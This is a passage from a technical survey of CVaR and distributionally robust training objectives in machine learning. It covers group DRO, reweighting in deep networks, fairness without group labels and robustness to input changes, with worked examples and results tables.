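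| Classifier | Error rate | Average logistic loss | CVaR, alpha = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 0.52 | 4.02 |
| Reversed | 90% | 1.92 | 2.13 |

CVaR training would select the reversed classifier. If it could also scale the outputs down, it would reach an even lower CVaR by setting them all to zero, which gives a loss of 0.69 on every example.

Hu and colleagues proved two results about surrogates. The first is that DRO training has a solution that picks the more probable class for every input, as average-loss training does. This result assumes unlimited data, a free choice of prediction function and a divergence defined by a differentiable function. CVaR does not meet the differentiability condition because it puts a hard cap on the weights, and the calibration theorem described earlier shows that CVaR training can fail when the tail is too small.

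Their second result holds for finite data and for any model with a single numerical output, including neural networks. In the worst-case distribution, an example's weight depends on its loss and never falls as the loss rises. Multiplying a gradient by such a weight gives the gradient of a steeper loss function, so average-loss training with that steeper loss could converge wherever DRO training does. For CVaR without ties at the threshold, the steeper loss is $\max(\ell-t,0)/\alpha$, with $t$ fixed at its final value. Under a mild condition, the steeper loss is still a valid surrogate for the error rate, so training still aims for the fewest errors on the training distribution. The steeper loss is also more sensitive to outliers, and Hu and colleagues conclude that it does more harm than good in classification. Their objection does not apply to regression, where the training loss is usually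 also the loss that matters after training.

Holland proves that minimising any of a class of objectives, including the tilted loss, also minimises the error rate when the prediction function is unrestricted. The theorem requires a smooth, strictly increasing transformation of the loss, so it does not cover CVaR or the mean-CVaR mix. The mix can fail in the earlier case with 10% of labels flipped at random, the hinge loss and a tail share of 0.05. As the margin towards the true class grows from 0 to 1, the average loss falls by 0.8 and CVaR rises by 1. The mix therefore recovers the true classes only if the weight on CVaR is below 4/9.

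### Reweighting whole groups

Hu and colleagues attribute the problem to reweighting each example separately, which lets the worst-case weighting put more weight on all the errors. They instead give every example in a group the same weight. The designer chooses the groups, which could be classes, subcategories, or the times and places of data collection. With the chi-square divergence and a small radius, the objective is the error rate plus a multiple of the standard deviation of the groups' error rates. Two classifiers with the same number of errors can then have different objective values. CVaR over groups, which a later section covers, has the same advantage.

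They compared the methods on eight datasets, using linear models and a Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.5. The table gives results in per cent for four of the datasets, with the classes as groups. The worst-case columns show the error rate under the least favourable class frequencies within the same radius.

| Dataset | Error, average loss | Error, plain DRO | Error, grouped DRO | Worst case, average loss | Worst case, plain DRO | Worst case, grouped DRO |
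|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 15.3 | 15.4 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| Letter | 14.3 | 15.2 | 19.3 | 36.6 | 34.7 | 22.5 |
| Satimage | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |
| MNIST | 10.0 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 14.4 | 15.9 | 13.8 |

Plain DRO had a higher error rate than average-loss training on all eight datasets. It achieved the lowest worst-case surrogate loss, so poor optimisation does not explain the higher error. Grouped DRO usually improved the worst case considerably while raising overall error somewhat, but on Satimage it did not improve on average-loss training.

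### Randomised classifiers

The zero-one result assumes that a classifier always gives the same answer to the same input. Zhai and colleagues avoid the result by picking one of several classifiers at random for each prediction. The loss on an example is then the probability of misclassifying it, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

Suppose five classifiers each err on a separate, non-overlapping tenth of the data, and we pick one uniformly at random for each prediction. Half of the examples then have an error probability of 0.2 and the other half have zero. The average error is 0.1, the same as for each classifier alone, but CVaR at alpha = 0.1 falls from 1 to 0.2. Randomising never makes CVaR worse for a given average error $R$, because CVaR is at most the smaller of $R/\alpha$ and 1, and a deterministic classifier reaches that bound.

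However, only the probabilities improve. In any one round of predictions, about 10% of the examples still get a wrong answer. A majority vote would make no errors here, because at least four of the five classifiers are right on every example. In general, a weighted vote is right on every example whose error probability is below one half.

Zhai and colleagues build such a set of classifiers by adapting boosting, which trains models one after another and gives more weight to the examples that earlier models got wrong. Their method, α-LPBoost, has four steps.

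1. Train a classifier with equal weights on all examples.
2. Find the weights, capped at $1/(\alpha n)$, that make the lowest weighted error of any classifier so far as high as possible.
3. Train a new classifier with those weights, and return to step 2 until there are enough classifiers.
4. Choose the probability of using each classifier so that the CVaR of the error probabilities is as low as possible.

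Steps 2 and 4 are linear programmes with the same optimal value when they use the same data. The weighted error found in step 2 is therefore the lowest CVaR that any random choice among the current classifiers can achieve. Only a new classifier that has a lower error under those weights can reduce it.

If step 2 has an extra term that favours even weights and every new classifier has a weighted error of at most $g$, the training CVaR is at most $g+\delta$ after about $32\log(1/\alpha)/\delta^2$ classifiers. This is around 7,400 at $\alpha=\delta=0.1$, and each tail share needs its own set. α-AdaLPBoost, a version that needs less computation, replaces step 2 with a rule that makes each example's weight grow exponentially with the number of earlier classifiers that got it wrong. The same set of classifiers can then be used for every tail share, and only step 4 has to be repeated.

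Zhai and colleagues tested the version that needs less compute on COMPAS, CelebA, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, training 50 or 100 networks for each. They ran five repetitions and plotted test CVaR against the tail share. When the tail share was small, the ensemble had a much lower CVaR on all four datasets than a single network trained on the average loss. At large tail shares the two were nearly equal, because step 4 put almost all the probability on the first network. The comparison with a single network doesn't show how much of the gain came from the boosting weights and how much from randomising.

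Training 30 classifiers took three to six times as long as training a single network, and CVaR improved slowly beyond that number. The gains in the tail came with lower accuracy on majority groups. The method is also sensitive to outliers, although it could be combined with the trimming used in DORO. Someone who can query a randomised classifier repeatedly can exploit it, for instance by resubmitting a credit card application until it is approved.

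### Models that fit every training example

A model with zero surrogate loss on every training example minimises the average loss, every mixed CVaR and the maximal loss. A model with near-zero loss on every example nearly minimises them all. CVaR is at most the average loss divided by alpha, so if the average loss is 0.0001, the CVaR at alpha = 0.01 is at most 0.01. Many parameter settings may fit the training data this well, and they can behave quite differently on new examples.

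Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied this problem with group DRO, which minimises the largest average loss of any recorded group. They used three datasets in which an irrelevant feature usually goes with the correct label:

- Waterbirds has 4,795 images of birds on land or water backgrounds. Only 56 show waterbirds on land.
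- CelebA is the hair-colour dataset also used to test DORO. Only 1,387 of its training photographs show blond men.
- MultiNLI has 206,175 pairs of sentences. The task is to decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in contradictions, and only 1,521 pairs combine entailment with such a word.

They fine-tuned ResNet50 image networks and the BERT language model. The table gives the test accuracy, in per cent, for the group with the lowest accuracy.

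| Dataset | Training | Average loss | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | To convergence | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | To convergence | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | To convergence | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 |

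At convergence, models trained with either objective had at least 99% training accuracy on every group, so the low test accuracies came from poor generalisation. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two objectives as performing similarly there, which is true of CelebA and MultiNLI, but on Waterbirds group DRO was 17 points better despite both models' near-perfect fit to the training data.

The strong penalty on squared parameters was 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual one, and it kept the networks from fitting every training example. The objective then determined which examples they fit poorly. On Waterbirds, the training accuracy of the worst group was 36% with the average loss and 97.5% with group DRO. Regularisation with the average loss therefore hurt the worst group. Group DRO changed average test accuracy by between −2.8 and +0.9 points in the regularised runs. A stronger penalty did not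 help BERT, so early stopping was the only remedy that worked on MultiNLI.

The model still generalised less well on small groups. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group and by 1.0 in the largest. Adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a tunable constant, raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

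Simpler reweighting achieved much of the gain on two of the datasets. Sagawa and colleagues also sampled all groups equally often, and tuned every method on the worst group's validation accuracy:

| Dataset | Average loss | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

### Does reweighting matter in large networks?

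Byrd and Lipton, in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), trained networks with fixed class weights in ratios of up to 256 to 1. The weights had a clear effect early in training, but for most ratios the effect eventually vanished. A penalty on squared parameters restored some of it, but dropout, another common form of regularisation, did not.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explained this by examining which solution gradient descent approaches when many fit the training data. When a linear classifier can separate the classes, gradient descent approaches the boundary with the largest margin, whatever the weights. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the analysis to weights that change during training, as they do in CVaR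 and other forms of DRO.

The argument is simplest for linear regression with more parameters than examples. Each gradient step adds a weighted sum of the training inputs to the parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one combination of them, added to the starting parameters, fits every label exactly. The weights affect the path and speed of training, but any method that reaches zero training loss ends at the same parameters. Zhai and colleagues prove nearly the same result for sufficiently wide neural networks.

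The results for wide networks and for classification require every example's weight to stay above zero. Pure CVaR can violate this requirement by giving no weight to examples outside the tail. A mixture that includes the average loss always meets it, because the average gives every example some weight, so the negative result can apply to the mixture.

Regularisation changes the outcome only if it visibly lowers training performance. For regression with a wide network, Zhai and colleagues show that if the regularised model's average training loss is below $\varepsilon$, its predictions differ from those of unregularised average-loss training by $O(\sqrt\varepsilon)$. The theory assumes very long training and networks so wide that they behave almost like linear models. The 17-point difference on Waterbirds suggests that real networks do not always behave as it predicts.

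A more recent paper, *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026), explains why early stopping helps. A small network was trained on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With the average loss, the network distinguished the large classes from each other by step 40, large classes from small ones by step 150, and the small classes from each other only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, training accuracy was balanced by step 70. In the paper's simplified model, gradient descent learns stronger patterns in the labels first, and the distinction between large classes is stronger than the one between small classes by a factor of about the square root of the ratio of class sizes. Suitable weights make the learning speeds nearly equal, but weighted and unweighted training reach the same final predictions.

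Weights also continue to matter when a large network is fixed and only its last layer is retrained, since that layer often cannot fit all the data. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, derive the best weight for the smaller of two classes. They assume squared loss and normally distributed features. If the class has share $p$ and there are $r$ parameters per example, the weight relative to the larger class is

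$$\frac{1-p}{p}+\frac{1-2p}{p}\cdot\frac{r}{2p-r}.$$

The first term is the usual ratio of class sizes. With $p=0.2$ and $r=0.2$, the usual weight is 4 but the best weight is 7. Once $r$ reaches $2p$, no finite weight makes the two error rates equal. In their tests on CelebA, the best weight likewise rose as the number of examples fell.

### Loss concentration and smaller models

Another way to avoid a perfect fit is to change the objective so that a perfect fit no longer minimises it. Flooding, a method from 2020, sets a floor for the average training loss and switches to gradient ascent whenever the loss falls below it. A later version, SoftAD, does this smoothly for each example, penalising losses on either side of a threshold. Holland proves that even for very flexible models, such objectives can have minimisers that do not minimise the error rate.

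Holland also trained networks on four image datasets with CVaR, chi-square DRO, the tilted loss, Flooding and SoftAD, and chose each method's setting by validation accuracy. All five could reach almost perfect training accuracy, and their test accuracies were essentially the same. The chosen tilt was always zero, which makes the tilted loss the ordinary average loss, and the chosen tail shares for CVaR averaged between 0.54 and 0.86. Flooding and SoftAD had much lower average test cross-entropy than the tail-focused methods.

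A model too small to fit the hard examples can only reduce its highest losses by doing worse elsewhere. Holland and Hamada (2024), in *Making Robust Generalizers Less Rigid with Loss Concentration*, retested SharpDRO, a method for images with varying amounts of added noise. SharpDRO gives more weight to the noise levels with the highest loss and also favours parameters around which the loss changes little. Earlier tests had used large networks that could fit even the noisiest images. With a small convolutional network, SharpDRO's accuracy averaged over noise levels dropped sharply, although it was the only method told the noise level of each training image. This is only indirect evidence about CVaR, since SharpDRO weights noise levels instead of individual examples.

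Their alternative transforms each loss to emphasise high values, for example with the CVaR expression $t+\max(\ell-t,0)/\alpha$, and then penalises the result's distance from a chosen threshold. In the experiments, they used $e^{0.1\ell}$ instead of the CVaR expression. With the small network, this method had the highest accuracy, averaged over noise levels, on all three datasets.

It is unclear how much of the gain came from concentrating the losses. As the paper states it, the transformed loss is never below 1, while the thresholds tried were at most 0.5, so training would never have pushed any loss upwards. The transformation also makes the gradients roughly 7 to 20 times smaller for typical losses, and all methods used the same learning rate, so slower training may explain part of the benefit. With a large network the order reversed, and SharpDRO was more accurate on average.

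## Protecting subpopulations that carry no labels

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and often nobody has recorded these labels. Developers of speech recognisers rarely know their users' accents, and *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) notes that US lenders are not allowed to ask applicants about race except to show compliance with anti-discrimination rules. CVaR needs no group labels, because it limits the average loss of every sufficiently large subpopulation at once.

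### An adversary who picks the subpopulation

The CVaR at alpha is the highest average loss an adversary can reach if they see the loss on every example and can pick any subpopulation that makes up at least a share alpha of the data.

To prove this, split the data into a subpopulation of share alpha and a remainder. Let $q_i$ and $r_i$ be the probabilities of example $i$ within the two parts. Together the parts must reproduce the data, so

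$$\alpha q_i+(1-\alpha)r_i=\frac{1}{n}.$$

Since $r_i$ cannot be negative, $q_i$ is at most $1/(\alpha n)$, the limit in the weight-cap form. Conversely, for any weights within that limit, solving the equation for $r_i$ gives non-negative numbers that sum to one. The permitted weights are therefore exactly the subpopulations of share alpha. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong also prove this for general distributions. An example can belong partly to a subpopulation, as the third-worst of the ten does at alpha = 0.25.

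Now take any particular subpopulation of share $p$, with average loss $L$. Each of its members has weight $1/(pn)$, which the cap for tail share $p$ allows. Because CVaR never falls as the tail shrinks,

$$L\le\mathrm{CVaR}_p\le\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\qquad\text{for }\alpha\le p.$$

The ten examples have 1,013 subsets with at least two members, and none has an average loss above 3.7. The guarantee covers the training examples and holds on new data only up to sampling error.

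### The guarantee from a mixture

A mixed CVaR gives a similar guarantee if the losses are never negative, as with cross-entropy and squared error. For each component there are two cases:

- If $\alpha_j\le p$, the component is at least $L$, by the inequality above.
- If $\alpha_j>p$, the adversary can give every member of the subpopulation the full weight $1/(\alpha_j n)$. These weights total $p/\alpha_j$, and the rest goes to examples whose losses are at least zero. The component is therefore at least $(p/\alpha_j)L$.

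Multiplying by the mixture weights and adding gives

$$L\le\frac{M}{\sum_j\lambda_j\min(1,\,p/\alpha_j)}.$$

The denominator is the total rank weight that the mixture puts on the worst share $p$ of the examples. No better bound is possible from $M$ alone, because the two sides are equal when every member of the subpopulation has the same loss and all other losses are zero.

With equal weight on the average loss and CVaR at 0.2, the ten losses give $M=2.35$. At $p=0.2$ the denominator is $0.5\times0.2+0.5=0.6$, so no subpopulation of that size can have an average loss above $2.35/0.6\approx3.92$. The highest average loss for a subpopulation of that size is actually 3.7.

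| Share p | Bound from the average loss | Bound from CVaR at 0.2 | Bound from the mix | True worst average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.00 | 7.40 | 7.83 | 6.00 |
| 0.2 | 5.00 | 3.70 | 3.92 | 3.70 |
| 0.3 | 3.33 | 3.70 | 3.62 | 2.73 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 3.70 | 3.13 | 1.82 |

The bound from the mix always lies between the bounds from its components. To certify a finished model, it is therefore better to compute the components separately and use the smallest bound, or simply to compute the CVaR at $p$. The mixture bound is more useful for showing what training controls. If a CVaR with a small tail share has weight $s$, a subpopulation of that share has an average loss of at most about $M/s$. Adding the average loss at $s=0.5$ therefore means that the subpopulation's loss is bounded by about twice the objective, instead of by the objective itself.

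### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied what happens when a company retrains a model on data from its remaining users. Users who get poor predictions are more likely to leave. Their group then supplies less data, so it has less weight in the average loss in the next round of training. Hashimoto and colleagues model each group's expected size in the next round as its current size times the fraction of its users who stay, plus a fixed number of new users.

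One of their examples shows how a small imbalance grows. The model predicts a single number for everyone, but the right answer is 1 for one group and −1 for the other. The loss is the squared error, and a group with loss $\ell$ keeps a fraction $e^{-\ell}$ of its users. When the groups are the same size, the best prediction is 0, both groups have a loss of 1, and new users exactly replace those who leave.

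Suppose one group has $\delta$ more users than this balanced size $\lambda$ and the other has $\delta$ fewer. Average-loss training moves the prediction to $\delta/\lambda$, which lowers the larger group's loss by about $2\delta/\lambda$ and raises the other's by the same amount. The excess becomes about $3\delta/e$, or $1.10\delta$, in the next round and keeps growing by roughly 10% a round while it is small. CVaR with a tail share no larger than the smaller group's share of users would leave the prediction at 0, because it would minimise the larger of the two losses. Both groups would then keep the same fraction of their users, and the excess would shrink to $\delta/e$, or $0.37\delta$.

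Hashimoto and colleagues used chi-square DRO instead of CVaR because they found it easy to optimise and it did better in their tests than other divergences of the same family. Chi-square DRO also bounds the loss of unlabelled groups. Members of a group of share $p$ are at most $1/p$ times as likely in the group as in the whole dataset, so the group's chi-square divergence, which is twice the radius $\rho$ used earlier, is at most $1/p-1$. A large enough radius therefore covers every group of that size, but it also covers distributions that no such group could have. On the ten losses with $p=0.2$, the smallest sufficient radius gives a bound of 4.42, compared with 3.7 from CVaR. Hashimoto and colleagues use a divergence of $(1/p-1)^2$, which is larger for any group below half of the data and here gives the maximal loss of 6.0.

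Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups whose data overlapped only partly. One linear classifier was accurate for both, but the best classifier for either group alone was right only half the time on the other. Each group gained 1,000 users a round and kept a fraction equal to its accuracy. With average-loss training, the groups started with similar accuracy, but in most runs one group's accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds. With chi-square DRO it stayed at about 80%. Even when the minority had shrunk to 1% of the data, the DRO-trained model classified 75% of that group correctly.

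They also ran a user study of text autocomplete. They trained simple next-word models on 366,361 tweets, of which between 10% and 90% were in African-American English and the rest in Standard American English. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each retyped ten tweets from one of the two dialects using one of ten systems, then rated the system from 1 to 5 and reported whether they would keep using it. For the minority dialect, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 0.70 to 0.85, with a slight decline for the other dialect.

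The researchers collected 1,000 survey responses at fixed dialect shares and used them to simulate the changes over time. They assigned each worker a dialect, whether or not the worker spoke it. The workers' comments suggest that they valued help with slang more than help with common words, so part of the gain came from a mismatch between the training loss and what users wanted.

### When the worst examples are only noise

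CVaR can be much too pessimistic about real groups, because the adversary can choose examples after seeing their outcomes. Suppose that 80% of people have unpredictable outcomes, and the model's loss is 4 for a random quarter of them and 0 for the others. The remaining 20% are predictable, but the model fits them badly and has a loss of 3 on each. At alpha = 0.2, the tail consists entirely of the quarter of the majority with a loss of 4. These people differ from the rest of the majority only by chance, so a new sample would put different people in the tail.

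Now suppose a change to the model would reduce the minority's loss from 3 to 1 and leave the majority's losses unchanged.

| Objective | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| CVaR, alpha = 0.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Half average, half CVaR | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| CVaR of each person's expected loss | 3.0 | 1.0 |

CVaR alone gives no reason to make the change, and the mixed objective gives one only through its average-loss term. The last objective averages each person's loss over the possible outcomes before taking the tail, so its tail contains the minority.

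Noise is one reason Hashimoto and colleagues consider their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminal justice or admissions. The high-loss subpopulation it protects may differ from the demographic groups that have suffered discrimination. An attacker could also insert a set of bad examples that looks just like a neglected minority.

### Averaging over labels first

Duchi and colleagues let the adversary choose a subpopulation by its inputs $x$ but not by its labels. The objective is the CVaR of the expected loss at each input,

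$$\min_t\left\{t+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_x\max\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid x]-t,\,0\big)\right\}.$$

It never exceeds ordinary CVaR, and the two are equal when the input determines the label. The guarantee assumes that people with the same input have the same distribution of labels in every subpopulation. This is reasonable when annotators assign labels from the input alone, but doubtful when predicting reoffending, because unrecorded facts such as income or location affect the outcome and may differ between groups. Duchi and colleagues extend the method to these cases by setting a limit on how much the unrecorded facts can change the expected loss. As this limit grows, the method approaches ordinary tail training.

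The expected loss is easy to estimate when several people have labelled each input. With $n$ inputs and $m$ labels for each, the error in the objective shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\min(m,n)}$. But most inputs have only one label, so the method assumes that similar inputs have similar expected losses. It can move part of the loss from one example to another, with a penalty proportional to the distance between their inputs, and it then emphasises the losses that remain above a threshold. The penalty for spreading out a high loss is small when the losses around it are low, but large when the whole region has high losses, because the loss must be moved far.

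A smoothness setting controls the penalty for moving loss. The method becomes average-loss training if there is no penalty, and ordinary tail training if the penalty is large enough to prevent any movement. In most of the experiments, the final step used the root mean square of the excess losses, as in chi-square DRO, instead of their mean.

Two practical drawbacks are that the method needs a variable for every pair of examples and that its proven error bound shrinks very slowly when there are many input features. With ten features, the bound shrinks like $n^{-1/11}$, so halving it takes about 2,000 times as much data. In simulations, the method did much better than this bound suggests. With 50 features, it beat both average-loss training and ordinary tail training once there were more than 1,000 examples.

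In one experiment, models were trained to predict how similar people consider two words, using 1,989 individual ratings. Each prediction was tested against the average rating for that pair. All the methods had a low average error, but average-loss training was close to random on the worst 5% or so of pairs. Ordinary tail training cut the error on those pairs by nearly half, and averaging over labels cut it further. In another experiment, models trained on 1,500 red wines predicted the quality of white wines. Averaging over labels gave a lower error than either other method, on all white wines and on the worst shares of them. This result is encouraging, but no theorem covers it, since white wines are not a subpopulation of red ones.

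The effect of noise is clearest on COMPAS, the reoffending dataset used earlier to test DORO. Duchi and colleagues split the test data into two groups by each of seven attributes and recorded the higher of the two groups' error rates. The table gives this error in per cent for average-loss training, and the change from that figure in percentage points for the other objectives, with alpha = 0.4.

| Attribute | Error, average loss | Change, CVaR | Change, labels averaged first |
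|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 37.7 | +5.8 | −1.1 |
| Young | 44.6 | +1.2 | +0.4 |
| Black | 37.7 | +5.2 | −1.4 |
| Hispanic | 37.5 | +7.4 | −2.1 |
| Other race | 37.9 | +6.6 | −2.6 |
| Female | 37.5 | +5.9 | −1.9 |
| Misdemeanour | 37.6 | +5.1 | −1.8 |

CVaR made results worse for the worse-off side of every split, though the change for the "young" split was within the margin of error. Averaging over labels helped by one to three points in six of the seven splits, the exception being the split that initially had the highest error.

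### Tails over changes to a single input

Some papers apply CVaR over small changes to one input, such as slight noise in an image. The 2025 thesis on adversarial robustness described earlier does this, following *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022). The objective takes the CVaR of the loss over random changes to each input, then averages over examples. If these changes do not affect the losses, the objective equals the average loss, which is 1.0 on the ten losses. It gives no extra weight to a subpopulation if the model performs badly on every version of its inputs.

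Robey and colleagues use CVaR for a different problem, making a model robust to small changes in its input images. Adversarial training protects against the worst such change but usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, so they ask only that the model handle most changes. They minimise the CVaR of the loss because it is the tightest convex upper bound on the loss threshold that a chosen share of the changes may exceed. For every training image, they sample random changes, take a few steps to find the threshold, and then take a gradient step on the losses above it.

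The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The middle column is the share of test images that the classifier got right under at least 99% of random changes. Among the adversarial training methods, DALE did best on the last two measures.

| Training | Unaltered images | Right on 99% of random changes | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 94.38 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| DALE | 84.83 | 82.90 | 50.02 |
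| CVaR over changes | 93.82 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

CVaR gave much better protection against random changes with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, but no protection against an attacker who searches for the worst change.

In *It Begins with a Boundary*, Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023) found a flaw in the original goal of handling most changes. A classifier can get an image wrong and still incur no loss if it is right on nearly all the altered versions. With the zero-one loss, the CVaR version gives a loss of $\min(1,u/\alpha)$, where $u$ is the share of changes that lead to an error. At $\alpha = 0.05$, a misclassified image with errors on only 0.1% of its altered versions would incur a loss of 0.02 instead of 1. The proposed fix assigns the full loss whenever the classifier gets the unaltered image wrong and applies the softer penalty only to images it gets right.

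### When the loss distribution is uncertain

CVaR can also protect against the wrong tail if the estimated probabilities are wrong. Löhr and colleagues study this problem and adjust the predictions of a trained network instead of changing its training. They start from the idea that minimizing CVaR requires less confident predictions than minimizing average loss. If two classes have true probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the threshold for the cross-entropy loss is 0.5, the best prediction is about 0.61 and 0.39. The loss on the likely class then equals the threshold, and the loss on the unlikely class is as small as it can be without pushing the likely class's loss above the threshold.

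The calculation requires the true probabilities, and estimates are least reliable for rare outcomes. Löhr and colleagues therefore replace the single estimate with a credal set, a set of probability distributions that are all plausible given the data. They first make a local estimate from the labels of training examples whose features are similar to those of the new input. The credal set contains every distribution whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from that estimate is within a limit. The limit is inversely proportional to the weighted number of similar examples, so an unfamiliar input gets a large set. The prediction minimises the largest expected excess over the threshold across all distributions in the set.

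Suppose any probability between 0.1 and 0.5 is plausible for the second class in the two-class example. With the threshold still at 0.5, the best prediction becomes 0.5 for each class. This goes beyond reweighting, because plain CVaR can only give more weight to rare cases already in the data.

In a simulated driving task, a short route crosses three hazardous cells and leads to a crash on about 27% of drives, or roughly 10% per cell if the cells are alike. At that rate, there is a 59% chance that five recorded visits to a cell include no crash. A planner that minimised CVaR using the recorded crash rates took the short route as long as the data contained no crashes, because its estimated losses had no tail to avoid. The planner with credal sets always took the detour and never crashed.

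Löhr and colleagues also tested the method on medical images of tissue with increasing corruption. At tail shares of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2, the method's CVaR was no higher than that of two methods that train on the tail, including AdaCVaR. Its average loss was slightly higher under light corruption and lower under heavy corruption. These tests measure the tail over all images and do not show which subpopulations benefited.

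### A recent test on seven datasets

In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared their own method, MARLA, with others on seven datasets. The three medical datasets are GRACE (records of patients with acute heart disease), MIMIC-IV (intensive-care records) and CheXpert (chest X-rays). The table gives test accuracy for the worst group, in per cent. "Without groups" means that the researchers chose the settings by the accuracy of the worst class, and "with groups" means that they used group labels in the validation data.

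| Dataset | Average loss, without groups | CVaR, without groups | CVaR, with groups | MARLA, without groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 93.3 | 88.7 | 88.9 | 94.2 |
| MIMIC-IV | 72.1 | 38.3 | 76.2 | 78.2 |
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 75.5 | 75.5 | 90.1 |
| CelebA | 57.6 | 60.2 | 62.2 | 82.8 |
| CivilComments | 63.2 | 62.9 | 68.7 | 71.6 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 48.2 | 63.0 | 69.7 |
| CheXpert | 41.7 | 50.2 | 50.2 | 75.3 |

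Without group labels, CVaR beat average-loss training on three datasets and did worse on four. The differences on CelebA and CivilComments are within the variation between runs. On CheXpert, results for the worst group improved, but average accuracy fell from 88.6% to 73.7%.

Choosing the settings caused much of the trouble on MIMIC-IV and MultiNLI. When validation used group labels, CVaR's worst-group accuracy rose by 38 points on MIMIC-IV and 15 on MultiNLI. Labels for only some groups could fail to help. When the researchers tuned on age groups in GRACE and then tested on combinations of age and sex, CVaR reached 47.5% on the worst group, compared with 91.1% for average-loss training. An objective that uses no group labels in training may therefore still require them for choosing the tail share and deciding when to stop.

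MARLA also emphasises examples that the model handles badly, but it limits both their weights and the changes made to the classifier. It starts from a model trained on the average loss and gives each held-out example a weight proportional to $e^{\gamma(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the probability that the model assigned to the correct class. No example can have more than $e^{\gamma}$ times the weight of another, so a few extreme losses cannot dominate, and every example keeps some weight. The method then finds the few directions in the model's features along which the heavily weighted examples vary most, and adjusts the classifier only along those directions. Adjusting the last layer without this restriction did worse on all five image and text datasets. Gourabathina and colleagues warn that the method can still emphasise examples with noisy labels as if they were a neglected group.

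Another approach estimates the missing groups and then trains as if they were known. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) tests this on models pretrained for tabular data. Across five benchmarks, the average worst-group accuracy was 72.57% with estimated groups, compared with 73.66% for the same method with the true groups and 71.79% for group DRO with the true groups.

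## Fairness between known groups

When the training data record each example's group, a designer can apply CVaR to the groups' average losses instead of the individual losses. All members of a group then get the same weight, and the tail consists of the groups with the highest average losses.

Suppose four groups have the shares and average losses below. At alpha = 0.2, the tail contains all of group D and half of group C.

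| Group | Share | Loss | Weight in the average | Weight in CVaR at 0.2 | Weight in an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Value of the objective | | | 0.156 | 0.300 | 0.228 |

The maximal group loss, which group DRO minimises, is 0.40.

Group CVaR, like the grouped DRO of Hu and colleagues, can distinguish between classifiers that make the same number of errors. If the losses in the table are error rates, a classifier with a 15.6% error rate in every group has the same CVaR over individual zero-one losses as the classifier in the table, 0.78, but its group CVaR is 0.156 instead of 0.30. Averaging losses within each group also removes much of the chance variation between individuals, which can otherwise determine which losses fall in the tail.

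In return, group CVaR gives a narrower guarantee. It bounds the average loss of any population made up of the same groups in other proportions, provided no group becomes more than 1/alpha times as common. It does not protect a badly served minority within a group. A group whose share is below alpha can also have a loss above the CVaR, as D does here. To bound every group's loss, alpha must be no larger than the smallest group's share, and CVaR then equals the largest group loss.

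### Axioms for combining group losses

In *Fairness risk measures*, Williamson and Menon (2019) call a predictor perfectly fair if every group has the same average loss. For approximate fairness, their objective is the average loss plus a penalty for differences between the group losses. They propose seven axioms for this objective.

| Axiom | Their reason |
|---|---|
| Convexity | Otherwise, dividing people into finer groups could lower the objective |
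| Scaling | The units of the loss should not affect the best model |
| Monotonicity | The objective should not rise when every group's loss falls |
| Lower semicontinuity | A technical condition that avoids problems with limits |
| Translation | Adding a constant to every loss does not change the unfairness |
| Aversity | Unequal losses should make the objective exceed the average |
| Law invariance | Only the distribution of losses should matter, whichever group has which loss |

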